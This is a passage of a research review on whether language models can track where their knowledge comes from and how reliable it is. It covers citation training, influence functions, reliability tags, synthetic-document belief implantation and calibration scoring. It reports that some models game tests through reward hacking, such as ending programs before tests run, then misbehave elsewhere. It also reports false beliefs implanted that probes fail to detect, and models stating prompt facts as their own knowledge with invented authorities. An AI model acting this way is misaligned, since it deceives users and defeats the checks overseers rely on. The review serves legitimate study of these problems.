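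A model can memorise which title belongs to a document and still be unable to use that knowledge when answering a question. Under passive indexing, the share of invented documents the model could name after reading the full text rose from 27.0% to 74.6% with more passes over them, but the share it could name after answering a question fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Under active indexing, it could name 95.2% after reading the full text and 54.2% after answering a question.

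Some correct citations are probably good guesses. Wikipedia titles mostly name the subjects of their articles, which helps explain the 20.0% precision measured without any extra training. In a preliminary test, a Llama model with a billion weights answered 34.7% of trivia questions correctly but had a citation precision of 59.6%, so it often named the right article even when it got the answer wrong.

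To see how much guessing contributed, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles of the invented documents by their similarity to each question and its answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. Precision was 55.9% where the title was easiest to guess and 40.0% where it was hardest. Guessing therefore helped, but the model had also learned real links between facts and titles. A title that sounded right could still mislead it. For a claim about Boston handing out subsidised smartphones, it cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" when the source was a document about Boston's infrastructure projects.

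The researchers also combined citing from memory with searching for documents when a question was asked. They varied the quality of the search and measured how often answers about the invented documents were correct. Memory was mainly useful as a backup for poor searches. With a poor search, a system using only fetched documents got 19.8% right, one using only its weights got 31.9%, and one trained to use both got 36.1%. With a good search, fetched documents alone gave 62.2%, and a system that used its weights only when it classified the fetched documents as insufficient did about as well (62.5%). Always picking the better of the two single-source answers would have given 70.5%.

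*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to models with 8 billion weights, but with much coarser labels. When a developer adds a trigger to the prompt, the model follows its answer with a tag for the dataset that taught it the behaviour. With five datasets, the tag was right about 96% of the time. In a finer-grained test, the researchers also gave each of 199 invented authors a separate tag.

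A correct tag may show only which dataset the question resembles. A separate classifier with a billion weights did slightly better than the larger model (about 98%) without access to what that model had stored. Mo and colleagues point out that the tags stayed accurate when the model could answer with only a single letter, a restriction that defeated methods that compare the answer with the training text. But the model could still use the question. They leave open whether the approach would work with millions of overlapping sources, and warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags.

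### Estimating which documents changed the model

Researchers can also try to trace an answer without asking the model. The most direct way would be to delete a passage from the training data, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changes. Since nobody can afford to do this for every passage, *influence functions* estimate the result from the finished model. For a training passage *z* and an answer *z′*, the estimate is

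influence(*z*, *z′*) = ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

The loss L is low when the model gives a text a high probability. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how a small change to each weight would change the loss. If the gradients for the passage and the answer point in similar directions, training on the passage makes the answer more likely. The matrix H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. It is so large that researchers have to approximate it.

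*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this influence method to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data, and compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. The researchers then trained the model for one more step on each passage found. The influence method's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

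The passages that most influence a model to assert a fact therefore often don't state it. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that when a model doesn't know a person, it may guess from associations between names and nationalities. Such an answer is inferred, even if a document in the training data states it. Other results were just noise, such as a podcast advertisement retrieved for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. Influential passages were more likely to state the fact in larger models.

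The extra training step shows what would change the finished model, which may differ from what originally taught it the fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that half was very common. The first model got roughly 660 facts right, and the second still got about 400 of them. The filter may have missed some mentions, but the second model could also have pieced facts together from related text, in which case there is no single document to name.

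Sindlinger and colleagues then applied influence functions to facts that only the first model had learned. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 19% mentioned both halves of the fact and 66% mentioned only one. They also caution that the formula assumes training ended at minimum loss, which it rarely does, and that scoring passages one at a time can miss their joint effect. If ten handbooks give the melting point of benzoic acid, deleting any one may change nothing, even though the model needed at least some of them to learn it.

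### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data and keeps the most distinctive ones (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It fetches up to ten documents for each, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by keywords. It does not estimate the documents' influence on the answer. Because it uses a pre-sorted index, it can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

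If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace can show training pages that contain exactly those words. But the model may have learned the date from pages that worded it differently, and might have written the same sentence without the matching pages. In another example, a model solving a competition problem wrote out a calculation ending in 210 that also appears in its fine-tuning data. Users can't tell from the match whether the model recalled the calculation or worked it out. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

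Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses a language model to suggest related terms, so that a search for "vicarious trauma" also looks for "compassion fatigue". *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) trains a program to rank documents by how well they support a model's response. The program placed 52.2% of the correct documents in its top ten, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search.

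Even with better search, finding training text that resembles an output does not show that the text caused it, though developers sometimes describe matches as causes. The company Guide Labs compares the outputs of its model Steerling-8B by meaning with 11 billion pieces of training text. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* describes the matches as documents that "shaped" an output. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* more carefully says that the model traces an output to "the training data it resembles".

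### The right document, but no sign of a test

A model that correctly names the handbook from which it learned that benzoic acid melts at 122 °C may still be unable to tell whether the handbook's editors measured the value, copied it or estimated it. A single scientific paper can contain one melting point that was measured, one taken from an older paper and one calculated from similar compounds, and all three would have the same document identifier.

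Khalifa and colleagues' documents could not have taught their model to distinguish tested claims from repeated ones, because every sentence in them asserts something, such as where Lora Johnston works, without explaining how anyone found it out. The scientific papers in Huang and colleagues' benchmark contain measurements as well as assumptions and borrowed figures. But a citation counts as correct if it names the paper behind the question, whether its authors tested the claim or repeated it from someone else.

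A correct title at least lets a reader open the document and look for a test. To report the test itself, the model would also have to learn how the document supports each claim. Active indexing could perhaps teach this if the added questions covered whether a figure was measured and by whom, but Huang and colleagues' questions were about what the documents contain and which title to cite.

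## Training experiments: labelling text as reliable, unreliable or false

A document identifier can help a model name the document behind a claim, but it doesn't indicate whether the document is reliable. Researchers have also trained models on labels about reliability or truth, such as tags for good and bad sources and warnings that a claim is false. The results seem to conflict. One fairly small model learned to rely on one meaningless tag more than another, while other models came to accept claims that their training documents explicitly called false.

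### Learning which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment with tags in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people after replacing most of their names with random strings. Short definitions linked these aliases to people. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", xyz is the alias for Cleopatra and qwerty is a tag. The tags were also random strings, so the model had no information before training that one marked reliable definitions and another marked unreliable ones.

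In the first stage, the training data also contained questions and answers about the aliases, always in separate documents from the definitions. A definition with the reliable tag had linked xyz to Cleopatra, and the answers about xyz were true of her. For example, the correct answer to what xyz did was "Queen". A definition with the unreliable tag had linked another alias, abc, to Socrates, but the answers about abc were false of him. For example, the answer to where abc lived might be the UK. Connecting xyz with Cleopatra therefore helped the model predict other training text, but connecting abc with Socrates did not.

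The second stage contained only definitions, with new aliases for new people. For example, a definition with the reliable tag might link bgn to Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag might link qwe to Curie. Training included no questions about these aliases, so the model had nothing to gain at this stage from treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as right if it fitted the person in the definition. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag.

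Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage of training changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do that. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, each with fresh aliases and tags. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference didn't come from memorising one kind better.

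The effect depended on how well the tag predicted the answers. When half the definitions with each tag were right, the model treated the tags alike. When the tags were accurate for 95% of people, it relied on them more than on the answers. It absorbed definitions more when they had the reliable tag but the answers contradicted them than when they had the unreliable tag but the answers confirmed them.

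Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at about a billion weights and grew with model size. The researchers had expected this, because a model can't notice that a definition is wrong unless it knows, for example, that Socrates didn't live in the UK. They also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and, in a modified form, in a network that classifies images.

Some definitions in the second stage carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained. A model that had learned to distrust one tag might trust a new tag as much as the reliable one, but that would not explain why it did better with the new tag. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

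A model may absorb a claim according to its label without remembering the label. The researchers trained probes to predict, from the model's activations while it answered a question about an alias, which tag had been on the definition. The probes did no better than chance when the tag came before the alias, as in the standard format, but succeeded when the alias came first. The standard training had changed what the model learned without leaving a record of the source that a simple probe could find. A model trained this way might favour claims from good sources and still be unable to name the source of any of them.

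The cause of the effect is uncertain. Before the second stage began, the gradient for a definition was already more similar in direction to the gradients for its questions when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable tag. Learning a definition with the reliable tag would therefore help more with its questions. The researchers do not know what produced this alignment. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as an inference in which the model concludes that a source is reliable because the consequences of its statements appear elsewhere in the training data.

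"Reliable" in this experiment only means that a source agrees with other training text. If many websites repeat a myth, a source that also repeats it will seem reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

### Warnings that a claim is false

In *Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026), plain-language warnings did little to stop a model from believing a false claim. Such warnings should be easier to learn from than random tags, since a model can understand them from the start. Fine-tuning on documents that presented the claim and repeatedly called it false raised the model's belief in it from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% for documents without the warnings. When the model read the documents with warnings in its context instead, it identified the claim as false.

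*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found much the same with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. In this method, researchers describe an imaginary world in which some claim is true and have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents from that world. They then train a second model on these documents as if they were ordinary text. To implant the false claim that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. In these studies, "belief" means that a model answers and acts as though the claim were true.

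The researchers implanted 24 false claims in a language model by training it on synthetic documents. The claims ranged from plausible news to egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. In one variation, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also summarised the false claims and pointed out which parts were wrong. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily found the notice and concluded that they were false.

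Less explicit signs of unreliability worked no better. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to famous people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also tended to make the documents more generic, so the tone may not have been the cause. Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated the documents on many subjects as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs.

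One kind of label did work. The researchers turned the material into conversations between a user and an assistant, and added an opening instruction that listed the claims, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. Neither the conversational format nor the instruction to pretend was enough by itself. When the conversations had only a notice that the claims were false, the model still came to believe the more plausible ones. When the instruction to pretend was placed above ordinary documents, it weakened belief without fully preventing it.

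Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction directed the weight changes to a part of the model that handles role-play, leaving its ordinary answers unchanged, but they did not look for such a part. A simpler description is that the model learned to make the claims when told to pretend, and nobody told it to pretend during the test.

Another possible remedy is to put the negation inside the sentence that makes the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried a small version of this, skipping the first stage and replacing the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model was more likely to give the right name when asked directly who an alias referred to if the definition had said "is". But it answered questions about the person, such as where they had lived, no better after "is" than after "is not".

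### How deeply a model believes an implanted claim

A model that says cakes bake at 450 °F may have learned only to repeat that sentence. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure the *depth* of a belief in three ways.

They first check whether the model uses the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. They might ask it to write software for a smart oven, explain the safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. Next they challenge the claim by telling the model that its training included something false, asking it to find the errors in a passage that contains the claim, or having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they use probes to compare the model's activations for the implanted claim with those for facts it had already learned.

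Training on synthetic documents did well on the first two measures, except with egregious claims. A prompt that presented the claim as true also influenced the model's work on related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. More time to think did not help models trained on the documents. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reversed its position while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, even though the prompts encouraged it to look for contradictions.

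Whether a model treated a claim as true could also depend on the question. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

For the third measure, the researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except when the implanted claim was egregious. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, then searched for any single direction in the activations that would separate the false claims from the true ones and from 20 facts they had not implanted. This exposed most of the false claims, but not the most plausible. It missed all the claims about events after the end of the model's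 training data and three of the five about earlier events.

Where the probes did succeed, the researchers suspect they were picking up on surprised wording instead of disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

These claims are useful for studying evidential status because nobody had tested any of them. The documents often presented them as tested anyway. For the claim that traders unconsciously set prices by the Fibonacci sequence, the documents cited an invented analysis of 14 million trades and an invented brain-scanning study. Even so, a linear probe could not distinguish the trained model's activations for the most plausible of these claims from its activations for genuine knowledge.

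A belief that passes such tests may still not affect later training as expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a loophole, for example by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can then misbehave in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then defended this view when answering direct questions, doing related tasks and debating.

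They expected that a model with this view would not start misbehaving elsewhere after it learned to exploit loopholes. Instead, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. An instruction in the training prompt that called the loopholes acceptable did prevent the problem. The belief is a value judgement, so the result may not apply to facts such as melting points or oven temperatures. But it means a model can answer every question about a claim as if it believed it and still learn from new data in ways that its answers would not predict.

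### Training a model to accept whatever the prompt states

Teaching a model false claims with synthetic documents normally requires a new round of training for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote hundreds of documents for most of them. They then trained the model to predict each document after a prompt containing its fact, but not to predict the prompt itself.

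The models then received prompts containing facts that had not appeared in training. The *belief rate* is the share of responses in which the model acted on the supplied fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The variety of facts mattered more than the number of documents about each one, and adding documents stopped helping at about 100 per fact.

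A model may accept a fact and still have a low belief rate. In a smaller comparison, the original model accepted 30% of the supplied facts, but only 8% without mentioning the prompt. When it accepted a fact, it usually named its source, as a model that tracks provenance should. Sutradhar and Roger counted this as a failure because they want to place models in convincing imaginary situations for safety tests. After training, the model stated supplied facts as its own knowledge and sometimes invented authorities to support them.

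The researchers also used a method that translates activations from the model's middle layers into words, and looked for words such as "false" and "wrong". When the prompt contained a false fact, these words were much more prominent in the original model than in the trained one. In the trained model, they were no more prominent than for true facts. But when a user pushed back, the trained model gave up its claims more easily than models trained on a single fact did. A further round of training, which penalised any mention of the prompt, raised the belief rate. Sutradhar and Roger caution that this round may have taught the model only not to mention the source.

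The study shows that fine-tuning can weaken a model's habit of naming sources. It did not test the reverse, rewarding the model for saying that a claim came only from its prompt.

### Web addresses and quality scores

Metadata in pretraining is a milder kind of label, since a web address doesn't mark a page as true or false. As the opening section described, placing addresses in front of documents helps models learn faster. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no such benefit from quality scores, but a later paper by the same group, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the scores do help if they are precise enough.

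The scores came from a program that rates how educational a web page is. The earlier study had rounded them to whole numbers, leaving only three levels (3, 4 and 5), but Fan and colleagues kept one decimal place. They also compared topic labels from a fixed list with more specific ones written by a language model. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks for models with 1.5 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

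| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 |

The differences in score are small, but with addresses or precise quality scores, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Supplying both brought no lasting extra gain. The benefits of addresses may also depend on how researchers test the model. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, they appeared when the prompt included five worked examples but not when it included none.

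In all of these experiments, the researchers measured how quickly the models learned and how well they answered general questions. They did not measure trust in sources, such as which of two conflicting sources a model believed. Addresses could improve a model's results by helping it group similar pages, even if it treats no group as more reliable. The results in the table fit this explanation. Three levels are enough to separate better pages from worse ones, yet only the finer scores helped, and specific topic labels helped just as much.

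Gao and colleagues leave open whether models learn to give more weight to useful sources or simply organise what they learn more clearly. Their finding that scrambled addresses work as well as real ones doesn't rule out the first explanation. A scrambled address is still the same for every page on a site, and the tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues were random strings too. A model could learn that pages marked 7dsjuj3a tend to agree with other pages.

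To measure how much a model relies on different sources, researchers could train it on conflicting statements about an invented person, some labelled with Wikipedia's web address and others with 4chan's, and then ask about the person without giving an address. Developers who already add metadata to their training text could run this test. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a released language model of the same name, describes putting each document's type, language, subject area and source before its text during pretraining. The report's reason for doing this is that the labels make the text easier to predict.

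### Why tags worked and warnings failed

The two main results conflict less than they seem to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a modest difference between two tags. In the first stage, the model absorbed even definitions with the unreliable tag to some extent, and the study did not show that it rejected them. Mayne and colleagues also found slightly less belief with warnings than without. The amount of text also differed greatly. Each definition in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' study is one short line, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for one claim. So much repetition may overwhelm a label that would have some effect on a single sentence.

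A further reason is probably that the tags helped the model predict other documents and the warnings did not, although no study has tested this directly. A definition tagged as reliable was useful for the questions that followed, while one tagged as unreliable was not. In a synthetic document about cakes, the text around the warning still gave the temperature as 450 °F, as did thousands of other documents, so learning the claim made all of them easier to predict. Remembering that the claim was false did not make any other document in the fine-tuning data easier to predict.

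Two results from Krasheninnikov and colleagues support this inference. The tags had no effect when they did not predict whether a definition was right. The effect also disappeared in a toy version, with numbers in place of people, when the model got many more training questions about each alias. The model could then learn nearly everything from the questions, and the definitions no longer helped. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, the model learned to use facts in the prompts, and those facts likewise helped it predict the documents that followed.

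The success of the instruction to pretend needs another explanation, since it too had no bearing on other documents. Research on *inoculation prompting* offers one. In this method, developers request an unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leave out the request afterwards, and the model then shows less of the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the request already makes the behaviour likely, so training has less reason to make it likely everywhere. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the contribution of the request as

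log P(response | prompt with the request) − log P(response | neutral prompt)

Suppose a model gives "450 °F" a probability of 1% after a neutral prompt and 80% after an instruction to pretend. Training could make the answer up to 100 times as likely after the neutral prompt, but at most 1.25 times as likely after the instruction, so training with the instruction requires much less change to the weights.

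This account doesn't easily explain why the longer of the two notices that Slocum and colleagues tried barely reduced belief in the plausible false claims. The notice summarised the false claims, so it should have made the rest of the document just as predictable. Perhaps the model learned the claims from the summary itself, or perhaps it matters that an instruction to pretend gives the model a reason to assert them.

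One experiment could test whether a model learns to heed a warning only if the warning helps it predict other text. Researchers would invent several thousand chemical compounds, write a short report of each one's melting point, and add a warning to half the reports that the figure is false. In one version of the training data, separate laboratory logs would contradict the figures with warnings and confirm the rest. In the other, the logs would contradict the same number of figures, but without regard to the warnings. Researchers would train one model on each version, then train both on identical reports about new compounds, half with warnings and none with logs.

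If usefulness is what matters, only the first model should be less inclined to accept new figures that carry warnings. If it isn't, the tags must have worked for another reason. Repeating the experiment with random tags instead of warnings, and with one report or a thousand per compound, would help to find that reason.

The same design could use the labels "measured" and "estimated" instead of warnings. If measured figures agreed with the logs more often, a model might learn to absorb them more readily, but it would still be learning about accuracy. To separate whether a figure was measured from whether it is accurate, the researchers would have to make both kinds of figure equally accurate. The labels would then help with prediction only if the content of other documents depended on them, such as audits listing which compounds a laboratory had measured.

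## Training experiments: scoring stated probabilities against real outcomes

A label such as "measured" seems to affect what a model learns only if it helps predict other text. Developers can also train a model without such labels. They have it state an answer or a probability, score that against what turns out to be true, and adjust the weights according to the score. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning*. What the model learns depends on how developers turn the outcome into a score.

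### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a grader gives a model one point for each correct melting point, and nothing for a wrong figure or for "I don't know". If the model has a 20% chance of guessing right, guessing on a hundred obscure compounds earns about 20 points, while answering "I don't know" to all of them earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong grading, declining to answer never gives the highest expected score, however unsure the model is.

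They also looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores a model's software repairs by running tests on them, so a score based on a real test can still reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining even on error-free text would lead a model to produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer when it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong grading discourages declining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

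Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper says 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) The 20% guess now loses 2.2 points on average, so declining is better.

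### A score that rewards the true probability

A threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below a certain level. To reward an exact probability, researchers often use the *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting. If a model gives a claim the probability *q*, its score is (*q* − 1)² when the claim turns out true and *q*² when it turns out false. Lower is better. If the claim is true with probability *p*, the expected score is

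*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on the model's answer, and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, an answer of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and an answer of 99% has an expected score of about 0.29. A scoring rule is *proper* if the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other answer scores as well.

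Many reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, the expected penalty for this claim would be 0.7 − 0.4*q*. That is lowest when *q* is 100%, so the rule would reward overstating confidence.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. The model in the opening section gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and gives every answer a 70% probability, so it is calibrated and scores 0.21. A model that gave 100% to the 700 right answers and 0% to the rest would score 0. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, so 0.25 is a useful baseline to beat.

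### Combining the score with correctness

Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. It could answer every question with nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by rewarding correctness as well:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

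Some strictly proper scoring rules fail when combined with a reward for correct answers. If a model is right half the time and states 50% confidence, the logarithmic score subtracts about 0.69 points, more than the half point the answer earns on average. The model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which carries no penalty.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model trained with the combined reward answered 62.1% correctly, about as many as one trained on correctness alone (63.0%). But its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone.

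On six other sets of questions, the original model had a calibration error of 0.40. Training on correctness alone raised this to 0.46, while training on the combined reward lowered it to 0.21. An error of 0.21 is still large, comparable to stating 80% confidence and being right 59% of the time. The model trained on the combined reward also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

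Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than from extra reasoning. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, the model trained on correctness alone was told to analyse its uncertainty, and its calibration error on the original task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

Removing paragraphs brings this experiment close to teaching evidential status, because a model could learn to lower its confidence when nothing in the text it is given supports the answer. But the reward still doesn't depend on whether the model read, recalled or guessed the answer. People also compiled the answer key, so matching it connects the answer to a test only indirectly, at best.

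### Hypotheses with real experimental results

*EDB-Bio*, a benchmark from the company Edison Scientific, takes its correct answers from the results of laboratory experiments and genetic studies. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) present it in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* It has 96,000 biological hypotheses for training, split equally among three fields, and 2,000 per field for testing.

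In the first field, a typical hypothesis is that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. In the second, it is that certain cancer cells need a particular gene to grow, which researchers test by disabling the gene. The third field concerns links between genetic variants and human traits, and a hypothesis might be that a particular variant lowers cholesterol. Whether each hypothesis counts as supported depends on a matching published result. A drug hypothesis counts as supported only if the change in gene activity is statistically significant, exceeds a set size and goes in the predicted direction.

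The model never sees that deciding result among its evidence. Instead, it sees up to 16 related results and states a probability. The researchers can also reveal the results one at a time and ask again after each. One hypothesis says that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence shows that the same drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and raised it by a similar amount in skin cancer cells. The other four results are a different drug that had no clear effect in the stomach cells and three unrelated experiments. (The hidden result supported the hypothesis.)

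Igoe and colleagues trained three variants of Qwen3-30B, which they call Ibis0. Two write their probability as text, one after reasoning and one without, and were trained with the Brier score. The third, a classifier, outputs a single number instead of text and was trained with the logarithmic score. The table compares them with untrained models. AUC here measures how well a model ranks supported hypotheses above unsupported ones.

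| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

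Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than they would have been if the models had always answered 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Training fixed this and also improved the ranking. Among the trained variants, the classifier had the best Brier score and AUC, while the variant that answers without reasoning had the lowest calibration error.

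The low probabilities may be partly reasonable. Half of the benchmark's hypotheses are true by design, but only about 9% of the original drug measurements show a significant effect, and only about 10% of the gene and cell-line pairs show that the cells need the gene. A model that has learned how rare such effects are would assign most of these hypotheses a low probability. Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.20 on the catalogue of genetic associations, which consists mostly of positive findings, compared with 0.34 for the drugs and 0.29 for the disabled genes. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar but weaker pattern.

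Telling the models to assume that half the hypotheses were true improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse. Stretching and shifting each model's probabilities with a formula fitted to known outcomes from the same field worked better. It lowered the Brier score to 0.200 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The trained classifier, with the same correction, reached 0.171. Much of the gap in the table therefore comes from how the probabilities are scaled, which anyone with enough past results could correct, but the classifier is still better at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Igoe and colleagues queried the two commercial models in July 2026, so later models may do better.

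The data split had a flaw, but it had little effect on the scores. For 53% of the genetic hypotheses in the test set, the deciding result also appeared in the training data as evidence for a different hypothesis. Removing all such overlaps changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

### How much each result should count

A model can handle evidence poorly and still give a good final probability, so Igoe and colleagues also examined how each new result changed a model's answer. They compared changes in the stated odds with changes in the actual odds that a hypothesis was supported. The ratio β is 1 if the model's changes are the right size on average, and below 1 if the model overreacts.

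Every model overreacted. For Qwen3 without reasoning, β was 0.13, so when it raised its stated odds tenfold, the actual odds had risen by only about a third. Training raised β to 0.89, the only value statistically compatible with 1. The classifier's β was only 0.41, despite its excellent Brier score. Random variation in the other models' written probabilities lowers their β and exaggerates their overreaction, but the classifier's output has no such variation.

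The order of the results also affected some models. The researchers put one persuasive result at different positions among nine neutral ones. Putting it first instead of later raised the classifier's odds by about 26%, enough to move a probability from 50% to 56%. Position had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly more weight to later results.

In another check, they paired a supporting result with one that showed an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. They expected the pair to shift the log-odds by the sum of the shifts from each result alone. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning departed from this sum by far the most, and GPT-5.6 Sol the least. Exact agreement is a strict demand, though, because weights of evidence add up only if the results are independent given the hypothesis. A reader may also learn from two contradictory results that a drug's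 effect varies between cell types.

Models also misjudged which results were relevant, at least according to the biologists who ranked the types of evidence. All of them gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism, and all except Ibis0 gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's overall effect on thousands of genes. Claude Opus 5 relied on these summaries more than on measurements of the gene in question. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ranking may be wrong in places. In this report's terms, the ranking is endorsed, and the benchmark does not test it.

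### Choosing the next experiment

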